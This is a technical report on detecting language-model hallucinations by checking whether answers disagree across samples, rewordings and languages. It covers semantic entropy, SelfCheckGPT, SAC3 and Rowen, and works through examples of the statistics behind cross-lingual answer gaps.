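# Cross-lingual answer disagreement as a signal for detecting hallucination

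## Detecting hallucination by asking the model again

Large language models sometimes give different answers to the same factual question in different languages. In *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, Xing, He and colleagues (2024) show that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, named Paris Saint-Germain as Lionel Messi's team when asked in English and Spanish, but FC Barcelona when asked in Chinese and Japanese. A cross-lingual disagreement occurs when a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning between languages. Several research groups have proposed treating such a disagreement as a warning that the answer may be false. The system can then withhold the answer or look it up.

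In the Messi example, the model's Chinese and Japanese answers, which named Barcelona, were out of date rather than made up. Messi played for Barcelona until 2021, when he moved to Paris. Xing and colleagues count Paris as the correct answer, though he left that club in 2023. They treat timeliness as a separate kind of inconsistency and measure it on 136 questions whose answers change over the years. Comparing the two answers shows that they cannot both be current, but it does not show which one is wrong, or whether the error is an old fact or an invented one.

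### Working from the answers alone

A hallucination is a fluent answer that states something false or made up. Cross-lingual checks mostly deal with wrong answers to factual questions that the model answers from memory, without consulting documents. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus on a narrower class they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary and change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats because it learned them from its training data. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, make much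 the same distinction and list outdated information among the causes of the persistent errors.

Comparing an answer with a database can reveal an error, but only if the database covers the fact. Another option is to inspect the model's workings, such as the probability it assigned to each word or its internal activations, but companies that sell access to a model over the internet often expose neither. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sixteen detectors, calls a method "black-box" if it needs only the model's output text. A black-box detector with no documents to consult can get more evidence only from the model itself.

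The simplest method is same-language resampling, which puts the same question to the model several times in one language and compares the answers. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain in *SelfCheckGPT* why this might work, using Lionel Messi as an example. A model trained on a lot of text about him will complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer" nearly every time. For "John Smith is a", the training text supports no particular continuation, so the probability spreads over many professions and repeated samples will contradict one another.

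SelfCheckGPT uses this idea to score each sentence of a response. The model writes its main response at temperature zero, then twenty more responses to the same prompt at temperature one. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is. In the best-performing version, a language model compares every sentence of the main response with each of the twenty samples and judges whether the sample supports the sentence. Each "yes" counts as 0 and each "no" as 1, and the sentence's hallucination score is the average.

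Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 encyclopaedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate, so random guessing would score 73.0 on the area under the precision-recall curve for finding inaccurate sentences. SelfCheckGPT, using twenty extra responses, scored 93.4, against 87.5 for the best method based on GPT-3's own word probabilities. The gap was wider for finding the rarer accurate sentences, where SelfCheckGPT scored 67.1, against 54.0 for the word probabilities and 27.0 for guessing. These results may not hold for models other than GPT-3 or for texts other than biographies.

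### Counting meanings

Short answers allow a tidier calculation. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues later developed it further. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall together.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads.

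If the word probabilities are available, they determine the weight of each group. If they are not, the share of samples in each group will do, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version performs about as well. With $p_i$ for the share of group $i$, the formula is

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and seven answers say Lima, two say Quito and one says Bogotá. Then

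$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.$$

Ten answers with one meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with ten different meanings would give about 2.30. A five-five split between two cities gives 0.69, so it counts as less uncertain than a split of seven, two and one, which may surprise anyone who reads entropy as a chance of error. The entropy is also calculated for the question rather than for a particular answer, so it stays at 0.80 whether the user receives Lima or Bogotá. A SelfCheckGPT-style score would be 0.3 for Lima, which three of the ten samples fail to support, and 0.9 for Bogotá, which nine fail to support.

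Both methods depend heavily on the matcher, the procedure that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. The matcher can be a similarity score or a language model. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge whether each of two answers implied the other, and grouped the answers together only if both implications held. In one case they report, the model being tested was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The matcher put these in different groups, so the method flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

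Matching answers is harder across languages. Xing and colleagues measured similarity between numerical representations of the answers, on a scale where 1 means identical. Even the correct answers in their twelve languages averaged only 0.849. GPT-3.5's answers averaged 0.706, but disagreement by the model does not explain the whole gap between that score and 1.

### Measuring a detector

Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, which doesn't group answers by meaning.

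Later scores are lower. Li and colleagues tested the detectors under one protocol on four newer open models, with five samples per question. Averaged over their question-answering sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66, and a version of SelfCheckGPT with a contradiction classifier scored between 0.63 and 0.74. Their sets include multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They still suggest that 0.79 is not a property of the method itself, since the same detector can do well on one model and poorly on another.

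A system can use the score to decide when to abstain, which means withholding an answer because confidence in it is too low. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the detector withholds the 20 most suspect answers, of which 15 are wrong and 5 are right. The model is now right on 55 of the remaining 80, so accuracy rises from 60% to 69% while coverage falls to 80%. A report of accuracy should also include coverage, because a system can look more accurate by answering fewer questions.

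### The wrong answer that does not change

Resampling misses a wrong answer if the model gives it every time, because the samples then agree and the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address such errors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how poorly resampling detects errors that a model repeats. They drew fifteen samples per question and called an error self-consistent if all fifteen matched the model's main answer in meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, depending on the model and the question set, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Some of this drop follows from the definition, since an error that never varies has minimal entropy. The detector can do worse than chance because some correct answers vary a little, which makes them look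 more suspect than the self-consistent errors. More worryingly, larger models in the Llama and Qwen families made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their errors were the kind that resampling misses.

Better ways of scoring the same samples are unlikely to improve detection much. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, estimated the best that any such method could do by training a neural network to predict hallucination from the full table of which sampled answers imply which others. The best existing methods already performed nearly as well as this network. To do better, a detector needs evidence that the repeated samples do not contain.

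Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, checked for hallucination by rewording the question and by asking a second model. In their example, ChatGPT was asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" and repeatedly answered that it is not, because 7 and 13 divide it. The number is prime, and the same model said yes when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?"

SAC3 has a language model write ten rewordings of the question, then uses a second prompt to remove any that changed its meaning. The model under test answers each rewording, and a different model, the verifier, answers both the original question and the rewordings. A matcher then compares whole question-and-answer pairs, because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" and "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" express the same belief. The score is a weighted sum of the rates of disagreement.

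The paper's most striking results deserve the least weight because the right answer never varied within a question set, and Zhang and colleagues supplied the wrong answers from a template. Rewording raised the AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994 on 500 questions about prime numbers, where the right answer was always "yes", and from 0.561 to 0.997 on 500 questions about American senators, where it was always "no". A model that tends to give the right word when questions are reworded will score near the top, whatever it knows about the individual case.

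Their tests with open questions and hand-labelled answers from GPT-3.5 are more informative. Rewording raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 on one set of 250 questions and from 0.705 to 0.772 on the other. Plain resampling also used ten answers per question, so the gain does not come from asking more often. Having the second model answer the reworded questions was less dependable, raising the AUROC further to 0.880 on the first set but lowering it to 0.727 on the second. A verifier can only help if it has some relevant information, and both verifiers often declined to answer the senator questions.

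Rewording a question can help expose a wrong answer that a model gives consistently, partly because an answer that is stable under one wording may change under another. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents cases in which Llama and Gemma models gave a wrong answer with high probability and low semantic entropy although they had the knowledge to answer correctly. Ganesh and colleagues found that on Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, changing the form of the prompt altered the answer to more than half of the questions while overall accuracy barely moved.

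On TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite common misconceptions, the errors mostly persisted across rewordings. Rewording cannot expose a falsehood that the model has learned well enough to repeat under every phrasing. It can also cast doubt on correct answers, since Ganesh and colleagues found many that depended on the prompt. They conclude that existing detectors detect consistency rather than correctness.

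### From rewording to translation

Translating a question changes it more than paraphrasing does, because a paraphrase keeps many of the original words and a translation replaces nearly all of them. The model may also draw on different training text, since people have written different things about a subject in Japanese than in Spanish. An error can therefore be constant within one language but vary between languages. If GPT-3.5 answered "Barcelona" on every try in Japanese, resampling in Japanese would have found nothing, but asking once in Spanish would have revealed the conflict. Rowen, a method from 2024, compares answers in English and Chinese in this way. Only experiments can show whether asking in a second language reveals more than taking further samples in the first.

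Asking the question again in another language can produce misleading disagreement in two ways. The model may have a knowledge gap between languages, meaning it can state a fact in one language but not in another, so its answers will differ even though the first was right. Translation noise, a change of meaning introduced when a question or answer is translated, can also produce a disagreement where the model had none. Rewording within one language carries a milder form of this second risk, which is why SAC3 filters its paraphrases.

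The literature has no settled names for the languages involved. In Rowen, the user's language is the "source" and the language of the extra check is the "target". In MKA, a method that withholds answers when languages disagree, the user's language is the "target" and the others are "auxiliary". In the work of Piratla and colleagues and in the ECLeKTic benchmark, which both examine how facts carry over between languages, the "source" is the language in which a fact mainly appears in writing.

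This report uses three plainer terms to avoid the clash. The question language is the language the user asks in and expects the answer in. A check language is any other language in which a system asks the same question only to test that answer. The home language of a fact is the language in which people mainly or only write about it. For example, if a user asks in English who designed a small-town library in Norway, and the system repeats the question in Chinese, English is the question language and Chinese is the check language. The home language is very probably Norwegian, which neither the user nor the system has used to ask the question.

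## What it means when a model answers differently in two languages

A model can give different answers in two languages because it favours a different answer in each. It can also favour the same answer in both, but so weakly in one language that single samples rarely match. One English answer and one Chinese answer are not enough to distinguish these cases. Sampling repeatedly in each language would help because, with enough samples, the most frequent answers would match if the model favours the same answer in both languages and differ if it does not.

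Piratla and colleagues worked out this distinction statistically in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (October 2025, revised 2026). They studied the cross-lingual gap, the drop in accuracy when someone asks about a fact in a language other than its home language. Many earlier researchers blamed the gap on knowledge that stays confined to the language in which the model learned it. Piratla and colleagues argue that the knowledge mostly carries over but that answers in the other language vary more. They did not build a hallucination detector, but if they are right, many of the disagreements that a detector flags come from this variation.

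Suppose people have written about Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, mainly in Hindi, and we ask a model ten times in Hindi and ten times in German what year it was founded. To use invented numbers, the model might name one year nine times in Hindi, but in German name that year five times and five other years once each. Piratla and colleagues call this kind of error unbiased because the most likely answer is the same in both languages. If the German answers clustered on a different year, the error would be biased.

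Both terms describe how answers in the second language differ from the home-language answer, not from the correct one. If the Hindi answer gives the wrong year and the German answers favour that same year, the German error still counts as unbiased.

### The mixture model

The model treats a whole answer as one choice among $m$ candidates. Each candidate has a raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total. In the home language, the scores $z$ vary at random around a set of average scores $\mu_s$ with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and the answer $y_s$ follows from them:

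$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_s,\ \sigma_s^2 I), \qquad y_s \sim \mathrm{Categorical}(\mathrm{softmax}(z)).$$

In another language, the scores $z'$ come from one of two distributions:

$$z' \sim \begin{cases} \mathcal{N}(\mu_s/\tau,\ \eta\,\sigma_s^2 I) & \text{with probability } \pi \text{ (unbiased)} \\ \mathcal{N}(\mu_b,\ \sigma_t^2 I) & \text{with probability } 1-\pi \text{ (biased)} \end{cases}$$

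In the unbiased case, the average scores keep their order, but a $\tau$ above 1 draws them closer together and an $\eta$ above 1 makes them noisier. Both changes make the answers more varied. In the biased case, the average scores are different, $\mu_b$, and a different answer has the highest one. The experiments are meant to estimate $\pi$, the share of questions on which the error is unbiased.

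If the home language gives answer $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the other language gives it $q_k$, two single samples match with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Three propositions describe how that probability behaves:

1. When the knowledge did not transfer (the biased case), less scatter makes a match less likely, because each language settles more firmly on its own favourite.
2. When the error is unbiased, less scatter makes a match more likely, because both languages settle on the same favourite.
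3. When the error is unbiased, high confidence in the home language implies high confidence in the other one. Confidence here means the probability of the most likely answer.

The proof of Proposition 1 uses the case most favourable to a match, in which the model divides all its probability between the same two answers in both languages but ranks them in opposite order. If the top answer has probability $p_1$ in one language and $p_2$ in the other, the chance of a match is $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. This is 26% when the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and 14% when they are 0.95 and 0.9. The proofs of the first two propositions show only that bounds on the probability move in the stated direction, which makes the claims plausible but does not quite establish them.

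Proposition 3 gives a lower bound on confidence in each language. Write $g$ for the gap between the two highest average scores in the home language, $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, and $C_{\text{home}}$ and $C_{\text{other}}$ for the two confidences. Then

$$C_{\text{home}} \ge \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{4+2\sigma_s^2}}\right)\right]^{m-1}, \qquad C_{\text{other}} \ge \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{g/\tau}{\sqrt{4+2\eta\sigma_s^2}}\right)\right]^{m-1}.$$

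The same $g$ appears in both, so a fact with a wide gap at home keeps a fairly wide one elsewhere.

### How often two samples disagree by chance

A simpler case gives exact numbers. Leave out the random noise ($\sigma_s = 0$), allow ten possible answers, set confidence in the home language at 0.9, and let the scores in the other language be half as large, a relative scale of 0.5. If the other nine answers share the remaining 0.1 equally, the favourite is 81 times as likely as each of them. Halving the scores takes the square root of that ratio, so in the other language the favourite is only 9 times as likely as each rival, and its probability is $9/(9+9) = 0.5$. Any unequal split among the nine rivals would leave the favourite above 0.5, which makes 0.5 the lower bound. (The general inequality has to allow for noise and is looser, guaranteeing 0.88 at home and 0.27 abroad for the same scores.)

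Now draw one answer in each language. With equally likely rivals, the two match with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 9 \times \frac{0.1}{9} \times \frac{0.5}{9} \approx 0.456,$$

so they disagree about 54% of the time, although both languages favour the same answer.

If the most likely answer in the other language were instead a different one, also with probability 0.5, single samples from the two languages would disagree 94% of the time. One disagreement is therefore weak evidence of which case applies. Suppose that 90% of questions are unbiased and 10% biased, all with these same probabilities. Scatter alone would then account for about 84% of disagreements.

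Comparing the most common of ten answers in each language separates the cases far better. In the unbiased case the disagreement rate drops from 54% to about 7%, and in the biased case it rises from 94% to about 99%. These changes match Propositions 2 and 1, respectively, since taking the most common answer reduces scatter.

### What the experiments found

Piratla and colleagues tested their account on models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, taking ten answers to each question in each language. They used ECLeKTic and a mixed-language version of MMLU. ECLeKTic has about 5,500 examples in twelve languages about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and in the mixed version some answer options appear in other languages. The MMLU test is a less direct test of asking in a second language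 because it compares original questions with mixed ones.

For ECLeKTic, they turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings within each language. The distance between the home-language average and the other language's average fell steadily as they averaged more answers. They estimated $\pi$ as the share of questions on which averaging reduced this distance, which was about 0.9. For the mixed MMLU, they compared the most frequent options in the two versions and estimated $\pi$ at about 0.95. They therefore concluded that 90 to 95% of cases are unbiased.

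The ECLeKTic estimate is probably too high, because averaging brings two sets of answers closer together even when they have different centres. If $D$ is the distance between the long-run averages and $V$ is the combined variance of single answers, the expected squared distance between two averages of $n$ answers is $D^2 + V/n$, which falls as $n$ grows whatever $D$ is. The unbiased account predicts a falling distance, but a biased error can produce one too. Suppose a model always answers 1992 in the home language, and 1980 or 1990 with equal chance in another. The typical distance (the root of the expected square) falls from 8.6 years with one answer in each language to 7.2 with ten, although the model never answers 1992 in the other language and the typical distance stays above 7 however many answers are averaged.

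The ECLeKTic questions whose answer is a year provide better support. On these questions, accuracy in the other languages rose as Piratla and colleagues combined more answers, and for three of four models the remaining difference from home-language accuracy was no longer statistically significant. If the models had favoured different years in the other languages, combining answers should not have closed the gap.

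They also tested the trend in Proposition 3. They measured home-language confidence as the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one, and used a language model to check whether the most common answers in the two languages agreed. Agreement rose with home-language confidence, most clearly on the questions about years. The correlation fits the account, but the facts a model has learned well may also be those that appeared in several languages in its training data, and this comparison does not separate the two effects.

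### Answering with several translations at once

If scatter causes the gap, an answer that draws on several versions of a question should be more accurate. Piratla and colleagues tried two ways of getting one:

- In the translation ensemble, the prompt contains the question and up to five translations of it, and the model gives a single answer that must fit them all. None of the translations uses the script of the home language, so the model cannot simply read off the original spelling of a name.
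- In translate-then-answer, the model first translates the question into a language of its choice and then answers in the original one.

The main measure was the transfer score, the percentage of cases in which the model answers correctly in both the home language and the other language. On ECLeKTic, five translations raised it from 37.2 to 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 35.4 to 39.3 for GPT-5. Translating first raised it to 49.3 for Gemini and 49.1 for GPT-5. DeepSeek gained less than one point from either method.

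The transfer score also rises when a model simply gets better in every language. Separate accuracies for the home language and the other languages show how much of the gain has to do with the gap:

| Model | Plain question (home / other) | Five translations in the prompt (home / other) | Translate, then answer (home / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1 / 40.5 | 52.4 / 44.7 | 56.8 / 47.1 |
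| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 / 46.5 | 57.1 / 50.9 | 66.1 / 57.5 |
| GPT-5 | 53.0 / 45.2 | 52.4 / 47.8 | 66.2 / 55.0 |
| DeepSeek | 38.7 / 27.1 | 36.3 / 30.0 | 45.6 / 27.0 |

Translating first helped GPT-5 more in the home language than in other languages, so the gap between them widened from 7.8 to 11.2 points. Most of that gain has little to do with transfer between languages. The prompt also lets the model translate the question into the home language itself.

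Supplying five translations of the question gives results closer to what the account predicts. Accuracy hardly changed in the home language and rose in the other languages. The gap narrowed in all four models, from 12.2 points to 6.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The home-language figures have standard deviations of about 5 points, so the pattern across models is stronger evidence than any single model's result. Several translations can also correct a badly translated question, which would narrow the gap without any change in scatter.

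### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

Piratla and colleagues warn against trying to remove scatter by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable next word. They combined Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the questions about years, separately at temperature zero and at the default of one. This reduced the average difference between the home language and the others to 8.8 years at the default but only to 10.6 at zero. Accuracy in the other languages reached 70% at the default and 65% at zero.

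They could not explain this fully, and they note that some providers do not run the model at temperature zero when asked to. DeepSeek-V3, for example, converts a requested temperature of zero to 0.3. One likely reason is that always choosing the most probable next word turns a near tie into a constant answer. If the model slightly favours the wrong year at the first digit when asked in German, every repetition will return that year. The error then looks like a consistent bias, whereas ten varied samples would have averaged it out. A detector that asks once per language at temperature zero will give repeatable results, but the disagreements it finds may still come from weak preferences.

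Random sampling does not seem to be the main source of disagreement in every kind of task. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares the actions that tool-using AI agents take when they receive the same task in different languages. Removing the randomness made agents much more consistent within a language but left agreement between languages unchanged, so the gap between the two grew from 0.086 to 0.207. This does not contradict the results on ECLeKTic, because choosing a series of actions is different from recalling a fact, but it does show that random variation between samples may not explain a difference between languages. The difference may come from the wording of the prompt, which resampling does not change.

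### How far the account reaches

Piratla and colleagues limit their claims to the languages in their question sets and others that are well represented in training data. They do not know why answers vary more outside the home language. To test whether strengthening a fact in its home language would improve answers in other languages, they trained an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 200 passes over home-language questions, but the model memorised the facts poorly and the result was inconclusive. When they spot-checked examples that stayed biased after averaging, they found mistranslated questions, including one in which the festival name "Rock Basement" had become "Rock Cellar" in Chinese.

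Experiments that control what a model reads during training show much less transfer between languages. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained bilingual models from scratch and planted 2,048 invented facts in the training text, such as that a company sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared between 0 and 1,000 times in each language. For questions in one language, they measured how much one exposure to the fact in the other language helped the model recall it, as a percentage of the help from one exposure in the question's language.

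The figure was 0.9% for a small English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model with seven billion parameters. To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English, identical except that each had its own tokens, the units of text that a model reads. Facts did not transfer even between these copies, so separate tokens are enough to keep knowledge apart. When they used word-by-word translation to make Arabic share English tokens, the figure rose to as much as 12.6%.

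Results for Persian are similar. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every mention of the facts' subjects from a model's Persian training text, leaving English as the only source, and tested the model with wrong options that were hard to rule out by association. Very little knowledge transferred. The wrong options matter because a model can often guess a person's nationality from the name, and a correct guess in Persian looks the same as transferred knowledge. Guessing might also explain a case that Piratla and colleagues offer as evidence of transfer, a question about which body part of the Goddess fell at Pavagadh. Models answered it correctly in almost every language, although the web mentions the place only in Hindi, English and Korean.

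The systems that Piratla and colleagues tested are large commercial or openly released models with extensive further training, so they may well transfer facts between languages that a model trained from scratch would not. But the controlled experiments make it hard to treat the 90% unbiased share as a general property of language models. The share may be much lower for a smaller model or a language with little training text.

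Very strong scatter is also hard to distinguish from ignorance. If the relative scale in the worked example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the bound on confidence in the other language would be about 0.15, barely above the 0.10 expected from guessing at random among ten answers. The error would still be unbiased by definition, but ten samples would look almost the same as ten samples from a model that had never learned the fact in that language.

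The choice of languages affects how much answers vary. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) analysed five reasoning models on ECLeKTic and a similar question set. After allowing for each model's ability and its reading comprehension in each language, a correct answer was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely when the question was in the same script as the fact's home language. Sharing a language family made no significant difference, and once the script matched, neither did asking in the home language itself. Like Piratla and colleagues, Bandarkar and colleagues also saw more variation on individual questions in languages with little training data. The two results are not fully independent, since Bandarkar and colleagues thank Piratla for feedback.

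*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which tests regional knowledge, finds that some models answer the same region-specific questions better in the original language, while others do better in English.

### From a disagreement to a chance of error

A detector has to turn a disagreement into a probability that the answer is wrong, and Bayes' rule does this. It needs three numbers: the share of answers that are wrong before any check, how often wrong answers draw a disagreement, and how often right answers draw one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of answers are wrong, and that 80% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones draw a disagreement. Then

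$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.25} = \frac{0.240}{0.415} \approx 0.58.$$

Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are wrong, and 240 of those are flagged, as are 175 of the 700 right answers. So 58% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 10% of unflagged answers. Withholding every flagged answer would raise accuracy from 70% to 90%, but it would reduce coverage to 59% and withhold 175 right answers.

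A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence. It multiplies the odds of an error by 80/25, or 3.2, which is enough to justify looking the answer up but not enough to call it false. The result is also sensitive to how often right answers disagree. With the other two figures unchanged:

| Right answers that draw a disagreement | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong | Coverage if the system withholds flagged answers |
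|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| 25% | 58% | 10% | 59% |
| 50% | 41% | 15% | 41% |

If the matcher is perfect and a question has one correct answer, a right answer in the question language disagrees with the check-language answer exactly when the check-language answer is wrong. The first column therefore gives the error rate in the check language on questions the model gets right in the question language. This rate rises with scatter and when the model doesn't know the fact in the check language. At 80%, the check would be worthless because right and wrong answers would produce disagreements equally often.

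Wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones, which the method relies on. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, was tested on a multilingual version of MMLU, the average entropy of its answers was 0.41 for questions it got right and 0.98 for those it got wrong. The standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.33, so the two groups overlap a good deal, and some right answers vary as much as typical wrong ones.

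An 80% disagreement rate among wrong answers may be too high. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares six models' written reasoning in English with that in Chinese and Spanish. When both languages were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in 225 pairs and different ones in 137, so disagreement would have flagged only 38% of those pairs. The pairs come from questions that passed a filter for reasoning quality, and the 38% excludes cases where only one language was wrong, which disagreement would also flag. If only half of all wrong answers in the example above produced a disagreement, 46% of flagged answers and 22% of unflagged answers would be wrong.

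The meaning of a disagreement also depends on which language the user asked in. In the earlier example with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, if the most likely answer in both languages is correct, single samples disagree 54% of the time whichever language comes first. A disagreement raises the chance that the user's answer is wrong from 10% to only 17% if the user asked in the stronger language and the system checked in the weaker one, but from 50% to 91% if the languages were swapped. A match leaves about a 1% chance of error either way. A system that does not know which language is stronger for a given fact can therefore put more trust in a match than in a disagreement.

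## Asking the same question in English and Chinese

A detector that flags many right answers does less harm if a flag leads to a search instead of a refusal. Rowen, short for "Retrieve Only When It Needs", compares a model's English and Chinese answers and searches the web when too many of them conflict. A false alarm then takes extra time and money, although a misleading search result can still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

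Ding, Pang and colleagues describe the method in *Rowen* (2025), first posted in February 2024 and published at a conference in December 2025. Their main results come from gpt-3.5-turbo. Current models are much stronger, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the comparisons between versions of the method are still evidence about whether the second language helps.

### How the check works

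English is the question language and Chinese the check language. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The model answers the question in English, writing out its reasoning first (a chain of thought). The prompt tells it to examine any assumption behind the question before answering.
2. The model rewords the question in six ways that keep its meaning.
3. The model translates each rewording into Chinese.
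4. It answers all twelve versions at temperature zero.
5. For each rewording, the model reads the English and the Chinese answer and judges whether they are equivalent as answers to the question, replying only "True" or "False".
6. The system averages the six judgements, counting "True" as 1 and "False" as 0.
7. If the average is below a threshold, the model turns the question into a search query. It then receives the search results with its earlier reasoning and answer, and writes a new answer. Otherwise the user gets the answer from step 1.

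With $j_i$ for the judgement on pair $i$ and $\theta$ for the threshold, the rule is

$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} j_i, \qquad \text{search if } S < \theta.$$

Ding and colleagues tested different numbers of rewordings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and chose six. Increasing the number from four to six helped noticeably, but adding more hardly helped. The best threshold for the language check was 0.6.

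### A score worked by hand

Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Opera House opened. It opened in 1973, but the model sometimes gives 1959, the year construction began. The twelve check answers, which are invented, might be these:

| Rewording | English answer | Chinese answer | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1973 | 1973 | 1 |
| 2 | 1973 | 1973 | 1 |
| 3 | 1973 | 1959 | 0 |
| 4 | 1973 | 1973 | 1 |
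| 5 | 1959 | 1973 | 0 |
| 6 | 1973 | 1973 | 1 |

The score is

$$S = \frac{1+1+0+1+0+1}{6} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67,$$

which is above 0.6, so the system doesn't search. One more conflict would lower the score to 0.5 and start a search. Six judgements allow only seven possible scores, so a threshold of 0.6 simply means searching when at least three of the six pairs conflict.

This calculation doesn't use the first answer, which is the one the user receives. If that answer had been 1959, the score would still be 0.67 and the system would deliver 1959, even though ten of the twelve check answers are 1973. Like semantic entropy, the score applies to the question and not to any particular answer. Comparing the first answer with the twelve check answers would have revealed the error in this case.

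Conflicts between rewordings also don't lower the score under this rule. If the model answered 1973 in both languages to three rewordings and 1959 in both languages to the other three, every pair would match and the score would be a perfect 1. SAC3, which compares answers to different wordings, would probably flag that question. Temperature zero adds another risk because it can turn a near tie into a constant answer.

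Questions with only two possible answers are harder still, because guesses often match by luck. StrategyQA, the second main test set, consists of yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. If a model guessed yes or no at random every time, each pair would match half the time, and the chance that at least four of six pairs match is

$$\frac{15+6+1}{64} \approx 0.34.$$

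So with a threshold of 0.6, about a third of pure guesses would pass as reliable.

### The results on gpt-3.5-turbo

Ding and colleagues tested three versions of Rowen. The first uses only the language check. The second replaces the second language with a second model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and compares the two models' answers. The third combines both scores. They measured performance on TruthfulQA as the percentage of answers that GPT-Judge, a language model trained to judge truthfulness, classified as true, and on StrategyQA as accuracy.

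| Method | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection (the model reviews its own answer) | 42.99 | 62.40 |
| Multi-agent debate (copies of the model discuss the answer) | 50.83 | 65.73 |
| Rowen, second language | 57.39 | 74.00 |
| Rowen, second model | 56.29 | 72.40 |
| Rowen, both | 59.34 | 75.60 |

On TruthfulQA, the combined version beats LUQ, a method that estimates uncertainty by comparing several sampled long answers, by 4.26 percentage points. The language check alone beats LUQ, which scored 55.08%, by 2.31 points. Even if the test used all 817 TruthfulQA questions, a score near 57% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the smaller gain is not decisive. Ding and colleagues report a 16.74% gain over the strongest baseline, but that is the relative gain over multi-agent debate, which scored lower than LUQ. The gain over debate is 8.51 percentage points.

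All of these scores measure the final answers, after any search. They depend on how well the check detects wrong answers, but also on the search engine, how the model uses the search results, and the prompt for the first answer. That prompt's instruction to examine assumptions particularly suits TruthfulQA, where many questions rest on a false belief. A system with a poor detector could still score well if it had a good search engine.

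The scores put a lower limit on how many errors the check misses. On TruthfulQA, the combined version searched for 23.0% of the questions, and 40.66% of its final answers were false. Even if every answer written after a search was false, at least 17.66% of all answers were false and written without a search. That is at least 23% of the 77.0% of answers that the check let through. On StrategyQA, the combined version searched for 20.0% of the questions and got 24.4% wrong, so the same calculation gives a lower limit of 5.5%. The true figures are higher unless every search ended in a wrong answer.

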